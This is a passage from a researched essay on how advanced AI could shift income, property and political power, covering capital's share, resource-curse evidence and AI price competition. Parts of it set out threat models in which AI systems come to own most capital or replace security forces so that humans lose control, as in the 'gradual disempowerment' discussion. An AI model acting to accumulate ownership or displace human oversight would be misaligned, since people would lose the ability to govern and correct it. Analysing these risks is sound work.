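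Listing every leading AI company on the stock market would solve only part of this problem. A company that grows from $1 billion to $500 billion before listing and then doubles has multiplied its early investors' money by 1,000 and the public's by two. Small savers can get some of the early growth through listed companies that own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. But 42% of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022, and new listings wouldn't give them the money to buy any. The distribution of savings seems a bigger obstacle than the lack of listings.

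Owning AI developers may also matter less than owning capital in general. Nordhaus found that innovators kept very little of the gains from their innovations, and Trammell and Patel accept that much of the profit from AI may go to other firms. But under full automation, those firms would also pay their income to owners rather than workers.

Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because many of their workers produced little for lack of equipment and know-how. Companies that moved factories there got cheap labour, and the workers got better jobs. If robots run the factory, cheap labour is no reason to move it. Each country's income would depend on how much capital its people already owned. A few poor countries could still attract investment with natural resources, as the Gulf states attract data centres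 with their oil. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so this couldn't help most poor countries much, and foreigners own many of the resources, including about half of South Africa's.

### How close labour's share would get to zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. He points out that people stop investing when returns no longer cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. AI chips lose value quickly because newer ones are better. Albrecht suggests that depreciation of 30% a year is plausible. Adding 3% for impatience, investments would have to return at least 33% a year before depreciation.

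The case with an elasticity of 2 in the first table shows how much this matters. Suppose each unit of capital costs 100 to build. Its yearly return starts at 40% and falls as capital accumulates, but never below 16%. With a hurdle of 33%, investment stops when capital has doubled, and labour keeps 52% of income. With a hurdle of 20%, capital grows 36-fold and labour's share falls to 20%. With a hurdle of 14%, capital grows forever and labour's share falls towards zero.

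So a rising capital share can stop well short of 100%. Scarce land and people's preference for human work are more plausible reasons to expect this than rapid obsolescence. Suppose a $1,000 chip loses 30% of its value in a year because an equally good new one then costs $700. The first chip has to earn $330 in its first year, but the new one has to earn only $231. Investors therefore need less and less income from a given amount of computing, so they keep buying more of it. If chips stopped improving, they would also stop becoming obsolete, and the annual return investors need would drop to roughly 8% of a chip's price.

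Ben Thompson's *AI and the Human Condition*, in his technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that people will always have that preference and will pay for things such as art, company and sex because a human provides them. Thompson adds that 81% of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and about 1% do now, and that people could not have imagined beforehand the jobs that replaced farm work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* offers some support from household budgets. Computers do an enormous amount of work, but computing is so cheap that families spend many times more on restaurant meals.

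Even a modest preference for services provided by people could make a large difference to wages. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, owners eventually reinvest 56% of output and people consume the other 44%. If a quarter of that consumption went to services provided by people, labour would receive 11% of output, and wages would grow as fast as the economy. Korinek and Suh find something similar when society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

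That result requires people to keep spending the same fraction on one another while machine-made goods get better and more varied. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview Patel conducted with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, includes a reason to doubt it. People spend part of their income on machine-made goods, but machines don't buy coffee from a human barista, so money leaves the human economy and little comes back. And if the biggest savers come to own most of the wealth, as Trammell and Patel expect, the fraction of output spent on consumption will shrink too.

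Restrepo also doubts that a preference for people would survive a big enough difference in quality. Few parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine. Thompson's own example is podcasting, but one podcaster can entertain millions of listeners, so strong demand for human podcasters could make a few people rich and employ hardly anyone. Nursing and teaching small children would employ far more, if people still wanted humans to do them.

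### Whether people would keep what they own

Thompson also thinks inequality would matter less if robots could make everything for everyone. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responds to a similar argument in *Dos Capital*. He points out that someone would still have to give money or capital to people with no income, but he thinks the economy would be so rich that even a very small tax would pay for everyone to live well.

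Mowshowitz mainly objects that Trammell and Patel take human ownership for granted. He writes that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but that some of these are unstated, such as that people remain the main owners of capital and that the law protects property of any size forever. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property rights against a superintelligent AI to waving a card that reads "I OWN YOU" at the sea. Thompson, who is far more optimistic about work, also finds it odd to imagine machines this capable still obeying the property laws of 2025.

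One reason for doubt is that governments have taken property when they had the power and a motive, as the United States did with German chemical patents during the First World War. But people could also lose their economic position without confiscation. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to flow to whoever saves most and invests best. If the law let AI systems own property, they could reinvest nearly everything and would probably invest better than people do. By the essay's logic, they would end up owning almost everything, even if courts upheld every contract.

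Both dangers depend on who makes and enforces the law. Trammell and Patel believe democracy could survive full automation and redistribute the income from capital. Mowshowitz doubts that voters would keep control of the government once it needed neither their work nor their military service.

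## Whether governments would serve people whose work they do not need

Mowshowitz's doubt about voters draws on an old idea in political science, that governments look after people partly because they need something from them. Suppose twelve years of schooling cost $60,000 per child and raise the taxes that child later pays by $100,000. Even a ruler who cares only about money would fund the schooling. If AI did the work, schooling would bring in no extra tax, and the same ruler would have no reason to fund it.

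Several writers have turned this idea into a general argument about AI:

1. Governments and firms invested in ordinary people, and gave them a say, largely because they needed their work, taxes and military service.
2. Advanced AI, together with capable robots, would remove that need.
3. People in power treat others worse when they don't need them.
4. So both the investment and the political voice would fade.

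Without robots, governments would still need soldiers, nurses and builders, so advanced AI alone would reduce their need for people's work but not end it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress could stall, though METR's measurements show no sign of that yet. Even if it continues, the argument depends on two political claims: that people got schools and votes because governments needed their work, and that they would lose them once that need ended.

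### Three versions of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people. Companies and governments adopt AI because it works better, and those that hold back lose out to those that adopt it. Citizens have some influence over the state today because they staff its police, offices and courts. Even a totalitarian government needs people in its security forces, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI took over these jobs, elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, and citizens might no longer understand those laws.

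In their view, redistribution would not solve the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, the people who used to finance the state come to depend on it, and the government has a lot of power over them because it can stop their income.

A related argument, called the "intelligence curse", is modeled on the resource curse, the claim that states living on oil or mineral income treat their citizens worse because they need them less. Its proponents argue that governments would get their revenue from taxes on AI companies, and those companies would get theirs from the work of their machines, so the people in charge of either would have no financial incentive to educate or employ people. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a steep rise in that share would be a warning sign. Proponents expect this curse to be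 stronger than the one from oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run them.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar collapse as a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, thinks the rich might withdraw from the rest of society altogether. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars and spends the profit on food, cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes every step. With good enough AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots to do the housework and grow food on the family's land. The family would sell nothing, so the government would have no transactions to tax.

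| Version | Who ends up with power | The state's income | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI systems, and institutions that nobody really steers | Large, from AI profits | Measure and limit AI's influence, though nobody has a full plan |
| Intelligence curse | The governments and companies that control AI | Large, from AI companies | Strong democratic institutions, and an economy that still needs people |
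| Carvalho | A small human elite | Hard to collect | Competition policy and political reform |

Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. Better incentives for politicians would achieve little if politicians no longer made the decisions. A government firmly under democratic control could still fail its citizens if the rich had moved their wealth out of its reach.

### Why elites conceded votes and schools

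Historians and economists have several explanations for why people with power shared it, and AI would affect each of them differently.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. If a crowd threatened landowners, for example, the landowners could promise it a tenth of their income every year. But they would have no reason to pay once the crowd had gone home, and the crowd could foresee this, so the promise wouldn't calm it. Giving people the vote would calm them because they could then set the tax themselves. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found some support for this argument in the British election of 1831, when places near the recent riots by farm labourers were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform.

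Carvalho builds on this theory. If machines did the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and AI surveillance would make revolts easier to prevent. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments buy facial recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases help to suppress it.

But in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat of revolt that produced it. Democracy is in danger when elites can easily take the vote back and would gain a lot from it. In their later work on coups, elites are more tempted to overthrow a democracy in very unequal countries, where voters want more redistribution. This matters for Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality, because they rely on democracy to correct it.

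Oded Galor and Omer Moav emphasise factory owners, who had more to gain from public schooling as industry came to need workers who could read and calculate. They found that members of Parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industries were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902. AI threatens this motive most directly, because employers who can rent an AI system to do a task gain nothing from schools that teach people to do it.

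Governments also had other reasons to build schools. Prussia ordered compulsory schooling in 1763, when it had little industry. Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts in order to teach children obedience. That motive doesn't depend on employers needing workers, but a government that could use AI to watch everybody might not need schools to make people obedient.

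Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income tax rates far more than countries that did not, while wider voting rights had little effect by themselves. The top American rate, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that people thought it unfair that poor men had to fight while rich men profited from the war. An army of drones would remove that argument for taxing the rich. Still, Sweden built one of the world's most generous welfare states despite staying out of both world wars.

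Some concessions owed little to fear or need. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the British elite wanted a larger electorate so that politicians would provide public goods such as clean water, which they need to win over many voters, instead of the favours that can win over a few. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a revolution or a war. Disagreements within an elite and moral pressure from outside it could continue under full automation. Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would be enough, because rich people who no longer dealt with others might stop caring about them.

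People whose work is needed have also often received very little in return. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and gave them neither schools nor votes. In Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work but have no political voice, while the state gives its own citizens free schooling and healthcare. The hand-loom weavers made cloth for much of Britain but could not get a minimum wage.

The first premise is partly right, but it leaves out that people gained most when they could withhold something the powerful needed, or threaten them in some other way. Advanced AI would weaken both kinds of pressure. Whether votes could replace that pressure depends on why officials and soldiers obey election results, which these theories do little to explain.

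### What oil income does to governments

Oil states provide the best evidence on how governments behave when they have plenty of money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and concluded that oil helps autocracies survive, increases some kinds of corruption and helps trigger civil wars in poorer countries. One analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. Ross also found that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The usual explanation is that rulers use the money to keep taxes low and public spending high, and to buy the army's loyalty.

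Ross argues that democracies tend to attract more oil drilling than autocracies, because companies prefer to drill in countries with reliable laws. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries do. This counts against the possibility that oil and autocracy go together because autocrats pump more oil.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) raised a more serious problem. Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy even without oil, so comparing it with Portugal proves little. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. They found no resource curse, and concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited or suffered no harm.

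Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found no clear curse before the 1970s but a strong one since about 1980. Most of the earlier years contain little information, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies.

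| Period | How often autocracies became democratic |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Oil producers and other countries at almost the same rate |
| After 1980 | Other countries more than twice as often as those producing at least $100 of oil per person |
| After 1980, larger producers | Other countries five times as often as those producing at least $500 of oil per person |

Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 countries also lacked a comparison group. Most of those countries became more democratic, but countries without oil democratized much more. Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, at least for the period since 1980.

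By their explanation, oil began to protect autocrats when the income went to governments instead of companies. For AI, this implies that if private companies keep the profits, governments still need other taxpayers, but most people may get nothing. If governments take the profits in order to share them, they become more like oil states.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production to twenty years after it. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the general trend among these countries. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. The rise was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 8 points for those that peaked earlier, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Government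 revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years of the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

This fits the idea that rulers became more responsive when they needed taxpayers again. But the rulers also had less money for soldiers and supporters, and the study can't separate the two effects. These countries also did not catch up with the rest of the world. Those that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil before the peak, and the gap stayed roughly the same afterwards.

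Comparisons between countries mix the effects of oil with those of other differences. Brazilian towns allow a cleaner comparison because they share a constitution, and some receive royalties simply because they lie opposite an offshore oil field. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels found that oil-rich towns reported spending much more on public services, but that living conditions improved much less than this spending should have allowed. Brazilian mayors are elected, so elections alone did not ensure that the money was well spent. Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that the windfall at first helped sitting mayors get re-elected, but that this advantage later disappeared, perhaps because voters noticed how little they were getting.

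Not all autocrats neglect their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), which calls for taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens, is therefore wrong to claim that most people in Oman live in abject poverty.

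Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s, and public services helped win people over. Proponents of the intelligence curse argument reply that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once it has passed, and that surveillance and cheap drones could make such threats rare.

### Whether taxpayers demand more

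Another possible explanation for the resource curse is that taxpayers watch the government more closely because they think of the money as theirs. If so, people who no longer earned enough to pay tax might demand less of the government, even if they could still vote.

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) tested this in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where hardly anyone had ever paid property tax. In 2016 the provincial government randomly divided the city's 356 neighbourhoods into two groups. In one, collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for the money. In the other, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, as before.

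The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. The government also held public meetings and invited people to put anonymous assessments of its work in a box downtown. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a meeting or submit an assessment. They did so even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time, and an average of eight months had passed since the collector's visit.

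People who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who had only registered. At the meetings, many residents offered to pay later if the government did something for them first. One complained that the government was ignoring erosion in their neighbourhood and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that bargaining explains the results best, although some people may also have decided that a government able to collect taxes was worth talking to. If bargaining is the reason, it matters that people could refuse to pay. Someone who lived on a government payment would have nothing comparable to withhold.

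In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) compared taxes with windfalls in an experiment with 1,863 adults in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas. One group got 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40 at the time) for taking part and had to hand over 4,000 as a pretend tax. The other got 10,000 and paid nothing, so both groups kept the same amount. Canvassers then showed the first group how much of the district's budget came from taxes, and the second how much came from central government grants and natural resources.

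The people who paid the tax were 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget, and 6 points more likely to send in a postcard telling the district government to do a better job. But they were no more likely to return a postcard at all, so the tax changed what people told the government more than how many responded.

Paler also told half of each group how the district spent its money, including that only about 30% went on programmes and services for citizens. This raised by 44 percentage points the share of people who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. People who had paid no tax reacted about as strongly as those who had. People who live on a windfall may therefore still object to waste if they can find out about it, which makes a free press and open accounts more important in a state that doesn't need taxpayers.

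ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, thinks there is now considerable evidence that taxes increase participation, from many places and several research methods. However, the effects in these two experiments are small, and both measured what citizens did rather than whether the government gave them anything in return. They also tested what happens when people start paying a new tax, not when they stop. Citizens who have paid taxes and voted all their lives might keep complaining after their tax bills stop.

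### Norway and the pensioners

Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained one of the world's best-governed democracies. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich economies that have done well. Norway is the more important exception, because Botswana's wealth comes mainly from diamonds, and in Ross's review only petroleum is consistently linked to less democracy.

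Norway had advantages that most oil states lacked. According to the economist Steinar Holden, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Voters could therefore decide what to do with the oil money before any ruler had used it to take away their power. Most rich democracies have similar institutions today, which is a good reason to expect them to handle income from AI better than Equatorial Guinea handled its income from oil.

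But Norway has always depended on its people's work. Oil brings in only about 30% of the government's revenue, and the country's hospitals, companies and army all need Norwegians to staff them. Norway shows that democracy can survive a very large windfall, but not that it can survive full automation.

Pensioners are a better test of what votes can do for people who don't work. Most produce nothing for the market, couldn't fight in a war and have no job to strike from. Yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them and find it very hard to cut their pensions. Even Carvalho, who thinks welfare states are unsustainable, treats abolishing Social Security, the American public pension, as politically impossible.

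Retired people are well placed to win government support because they vote in large numbers, many paid contributions for decades, and almost every younger voter has parents and expects to grow old. People who have never been able to work because of a disability have fewer of these advantages, but rich democracies support them too, though often less generously. Under full automation, people without work would be an overwhelming majority of voters instead of a minority.

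The comparison with pensioners is imperfect because pensioners rely on other people to enforce election results. Human officials send out their payments, and soldiers and police officers, whose own parents may be pensioners, would probably refuse to help a government that cancelled an election. Pensioners also live among workers who could strike on their behalf. If machines did all of these jobs, voters would depend on whoever controlled the machines.

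### Whether existing democracies would hold

Most of the evidence on oil concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic. Ross found much less agreement about countries that were already democratic. Some studies found that oil made democracies more stable, others found no such benefit, and a smaller group concluded that the effect depends on a country's wealth and the strength of its institutions. The effects can take decades to appear. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for four decades, and some scholars credited the oil with keeping it stable, but after 1999 its elected government gradually dismantled the limits on its own power.

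National wealth is another reason for optimism. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. AI should make countries richer. But all those rich democracies also depended on their citizens' work, so the finding can't show whether wealth would protect democracy without that dependence.

Mowshowitz argues that abundance could also make generosity cheap. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60. If full automation raised output to 1,000 and all of it went to owners, a tax of 6% would give everyone else as much as they had before. A government might pay that much out of mild goodwill, or to avoid unrest. Qatar already provides well for its citizens without letting them choose their rulers. So the material gains from AI may be easier to protect than political voice. But people without a voice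 would have no way to object if the government later cut the payment, or to claim a larger share as the economy grew.

However, the comparison with oil states probably understates the danger from AI in one important respect. An oil state can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs people to guard the palace, collect information and run the ministries, so coups and mutinies remain possible. AI that could do those jobs would remove a limit that has applied to every government so far, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. The order in which AI replaces workers therefore matters a great deal. If AI replaces office workers while people still staff the army, the police and the courts, an established democracy has a good chance of voting for redistribution and getting it. If a government automates its security forces first, citizens could lose their protection while most of them still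 have jobs.

AI companies could also gain power over governments because they are harder to seize than oil fields. An oil field can't leave the country, but an AI company's data centres may be abroad. Carvalho imagines such companies threatening to cut off countries that tax or regulate them, much as workers threaten to strike. The government would then respond to its AI suppliers rather than to its citizens. The threat depends on a few companies controlling the best systems. If many firms could run capable AI cheaply, a government could switch to another supplier. Carvalho thought such competition more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

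## The market for AI so far: prices, competition and access

A government or firm can switch AI suppliers only if there are several good ones. Two of the five channels also depend on this choice of suppliers. Buyers gain when rivals push prices down, and know-how spreads when people outside the leading companies can obtain and adapt the models. AI has now been on sale long enough to check whether either is happening.

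### How fast prices have fallen

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Token prices are easy to look up, but a 2026 model does much better work per token than a 2023 model. Epoch AI therefore fixed a level of performance and measured how quickly the price of reaching it fell. In its data, which run to March 2025, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and performance levels, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last.

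This method doesn't account for the number of tokens a model uses, and newer models often use more because they reason at length before answering. If a model charges half as much per token but needs four times as many, each answer costs twice as much. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole test by the price per token. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025 among the models that offered the best value.

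| Test | Yearly fall in cost for the same score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software engineering | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A number below 1 would mean that costs rose, so the software result is compatible with no progress. It also rests on only 13 observations. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked price tiers instead of test scores and also found a large drop, with token prices falling about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices fell more slowly for expensive models than for cheap ones.

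But the best available performance became more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of matching the record on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that such costs will last, since every use of the model incurs them again. An essay from Epoch AI replies that they are only temporarily high, because the price of any given ability soon drops. The high costs matter most to buyers who can't wait for that drop. A bank needs this year's model to defend itself against hackers who have it, while a school can teach with last year's.

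The cost of using AI can fall because the technology improves or because sellers accept thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two by looking at open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the computing costs. On the science questions, costs fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models and 5.3-fold for all models, which suggests that shrinking margins explain little of the overall fall. In mathematics the figures were 4.7 and 11.7, so margins may explain more. These estimates are rough, but better software and chips seem to account for most of the fall in costs. Buyers would still benefit from those improvements if investors stopped subsidising AI.

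Competition also became fiercer in 2026. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that American firms paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in September. Part of that 41% drop came from firms moving to cheaper models, so it overstates the fall in price for the same ability. But sellers also cut prices, with OpenAI reducing the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and of the mid-range Terra by 20%. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* links these cuts to competition from Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

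Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* tracks the cost of completing a task at fixed levels of ability, which is closer to what buyers care about than the price per token. In November 2026 the firm found that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at coding as Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at about half the cost per task.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models matter to the price channel because they give buyers an alternative. They matter even more to the knowledge channel because people can modify them without the developer's permission.

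Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

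Open-weight models are further behind the frontier on some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months for finding and exploiting software flaws. The British government's AI testers estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

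A four-month lag is very short compared with those in earlier technologies. American firms took most of a decade to master German chemical patents, even after the government handed them over. But AI is also advancing much faster than chemistry did. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR measured, a model four months behind can handle tasks only about half as long. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, and open-weight developers may tune their models to well-known tests.

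Few American businesses have switched to open-weight or Chinese models so far. Only 3.6% of the firms on Ramp's platform use them. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for its customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A few very heavy users could explain both figures. Open-weight models can also hold prices down for people who never use them. OpenAI's finance chief pointed out that Luna, after its price cut, costs less than some Chinese open-weight models.

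Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with models they can change. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, which has too few speakers to interest large companies. East African cassava growers can check a plant for disease without a phone signal because the model runs on the phone itself. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it also reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can therefore adapt these models, but would struggle to build the next one from what the developers published. BASF's ammonia patents similarly left out the catalyst. Fuller disclosure is possible, as a Swiss public consortium showed when it released its model along with the data and code.

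### Who has gained so far

Many people use AI for free, so sales figures miss much of its value to them. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that value in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They offered American adults a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for money. By varying the amount, they found that people would need an average of $98 to give it up for a month. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million users gives a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion for 2024. The leading developers' American revenue from generative AI was only about $7 billion.

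That ratio is in line with Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create, but the estimate is rough. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some users may also value AI because their competitors have it. A freelance translator who would pay $98 to keep up with other translators is not $98 better off than before AI existed. The figure also excludes losses to people whose work AI replaces.

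Investors paid for part of this surplus. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It spent about two dollars for each dollar that customers paid, much of it on developing future models. Anthropic's sales were running at over $65 billion a year by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

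The cloud companies are investing even more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Much of this money goes to chipmakers, above all Nvidia, whose profit was more than half of its revenue in its financial year to January 2026.

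The clearest gains so far have gone to users and chip makers, while developers and cloud companies are betting on later profits. If prices keep falling, some of those bets will fail. Roytburg cites a Morgan Stanley warning that up to $300 billion in bonds could be vulnerable because the borrowers built data centres before they had tenants. Users might still benefit, since a data centre keeps working after its owner goes bankrupt, but the savers who hold those bonds would lose money. Computing would also stay cheap only as long as somebody found it worth replacing the chips.

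### Will a few companies dominate?

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers needs to recover the least from each. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. Korinek and Vipra found intense competition when they wrote, but worried that it might not last.

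Scarce computing power could have a similar effect. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When capacity is short, a company that secured chips and electricity years ahead has an advantage that a clever rival can't quickly copy.

AI can speed up its maker's own research, which is the newest reason to expect concentration. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. If a leader is four months ahead and starts to progress twice as fast as everyone else, it will be eight months ahead a year later, and the gap will keep widening.

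So far, the lag of open-weight models shows little sign of this effect. Epoch AI found in May that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's December figure of 93 days is shorter than Epoch AI's four months, but the two used different methods. Rivals can also use AI in their research, including models they rent from the leader. The feedback would be more dangerous if the leader stopped renting out its best models.

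Customers can switch easily between AI models. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, and found that apps commonly use several models at once and that new models gain most of their users within weeks. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch, so the study probably overstates how easily buyers in general switch. For example, a hospital that has connected one company's AI to its patient records will switch more slowly.

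By September, American firms on Ramp's platform were paying OpenAI 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents. Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year, which a seller of an interchangeable product could not do. Ramp's chief economist concluded that Anthropic probably had some pricing power but that it was shrinking. Since 1 August, Anthropic's price had fallen by 22% and OpenAI's by 38%.

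Competition authorities have worried more about who controls the resources developers need than about the number of models. In a 2024 report, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking AI developers with the same few technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, they warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and for the developers in the deals to change suppliers. Both reports identified risks but did not show that harm had occurred.

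On present evidence, the market for models is competitive and the market for the best chips is much less so. Nordhaus assumed that innovators' advantages shrink by a fifth each year, and an AI developer's lead seems to shrink far faster. But cheap or free models are worth little to a developer that lacks the chips to run them, just as Bell's free licences were worth little to firms that lacked other things they needed.

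### How a company with a social mandate should price

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to serve humanity as well as their shareholders. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask what such a company should charge if it were the only one with an AI that could do a particular job. Restrepo advises Anthropic on economics, as the paper discloses.

They start from the Lerner rule, a standard formula for the most profitable price:

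(price − cost) / price = 1 / ε

Here cost means the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage of sales the company loses if it raises its price by 1%. If ε is 3, profit should make up a third of the price, so a service that costs $10 to supply should sell for $15.

Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right-hand side with a number M, which depends on the company's aims. If the company cares only about profit, M is 1. The more it values the benefits to everyone else, the lower M is, and when M is 0 the company sells at cost. M is higher if the AI competes mainly with poor workers, or if the company wants to avoid disrupting people's work. A company willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for society, with no other aims, has an M of 0.5 and would charge $12 in the example.

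They then applied the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming AI could do the work of each at half the cost of a person. Their results imply the following prices for work that people did for $20 before AI and that AI can do for $10.

| Who sets the price | At launch | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Company that cares only about profit | $13.20 | $15.00 |
| Company that also values the total benefit to society | $11.50 | $12.00 |
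| Company that also wants to protect workers, low-paid jobs | $13.30 | $12.00 |
| Company that also wants to protect workers, high-paid jobs | $11.50 | $12.00 |
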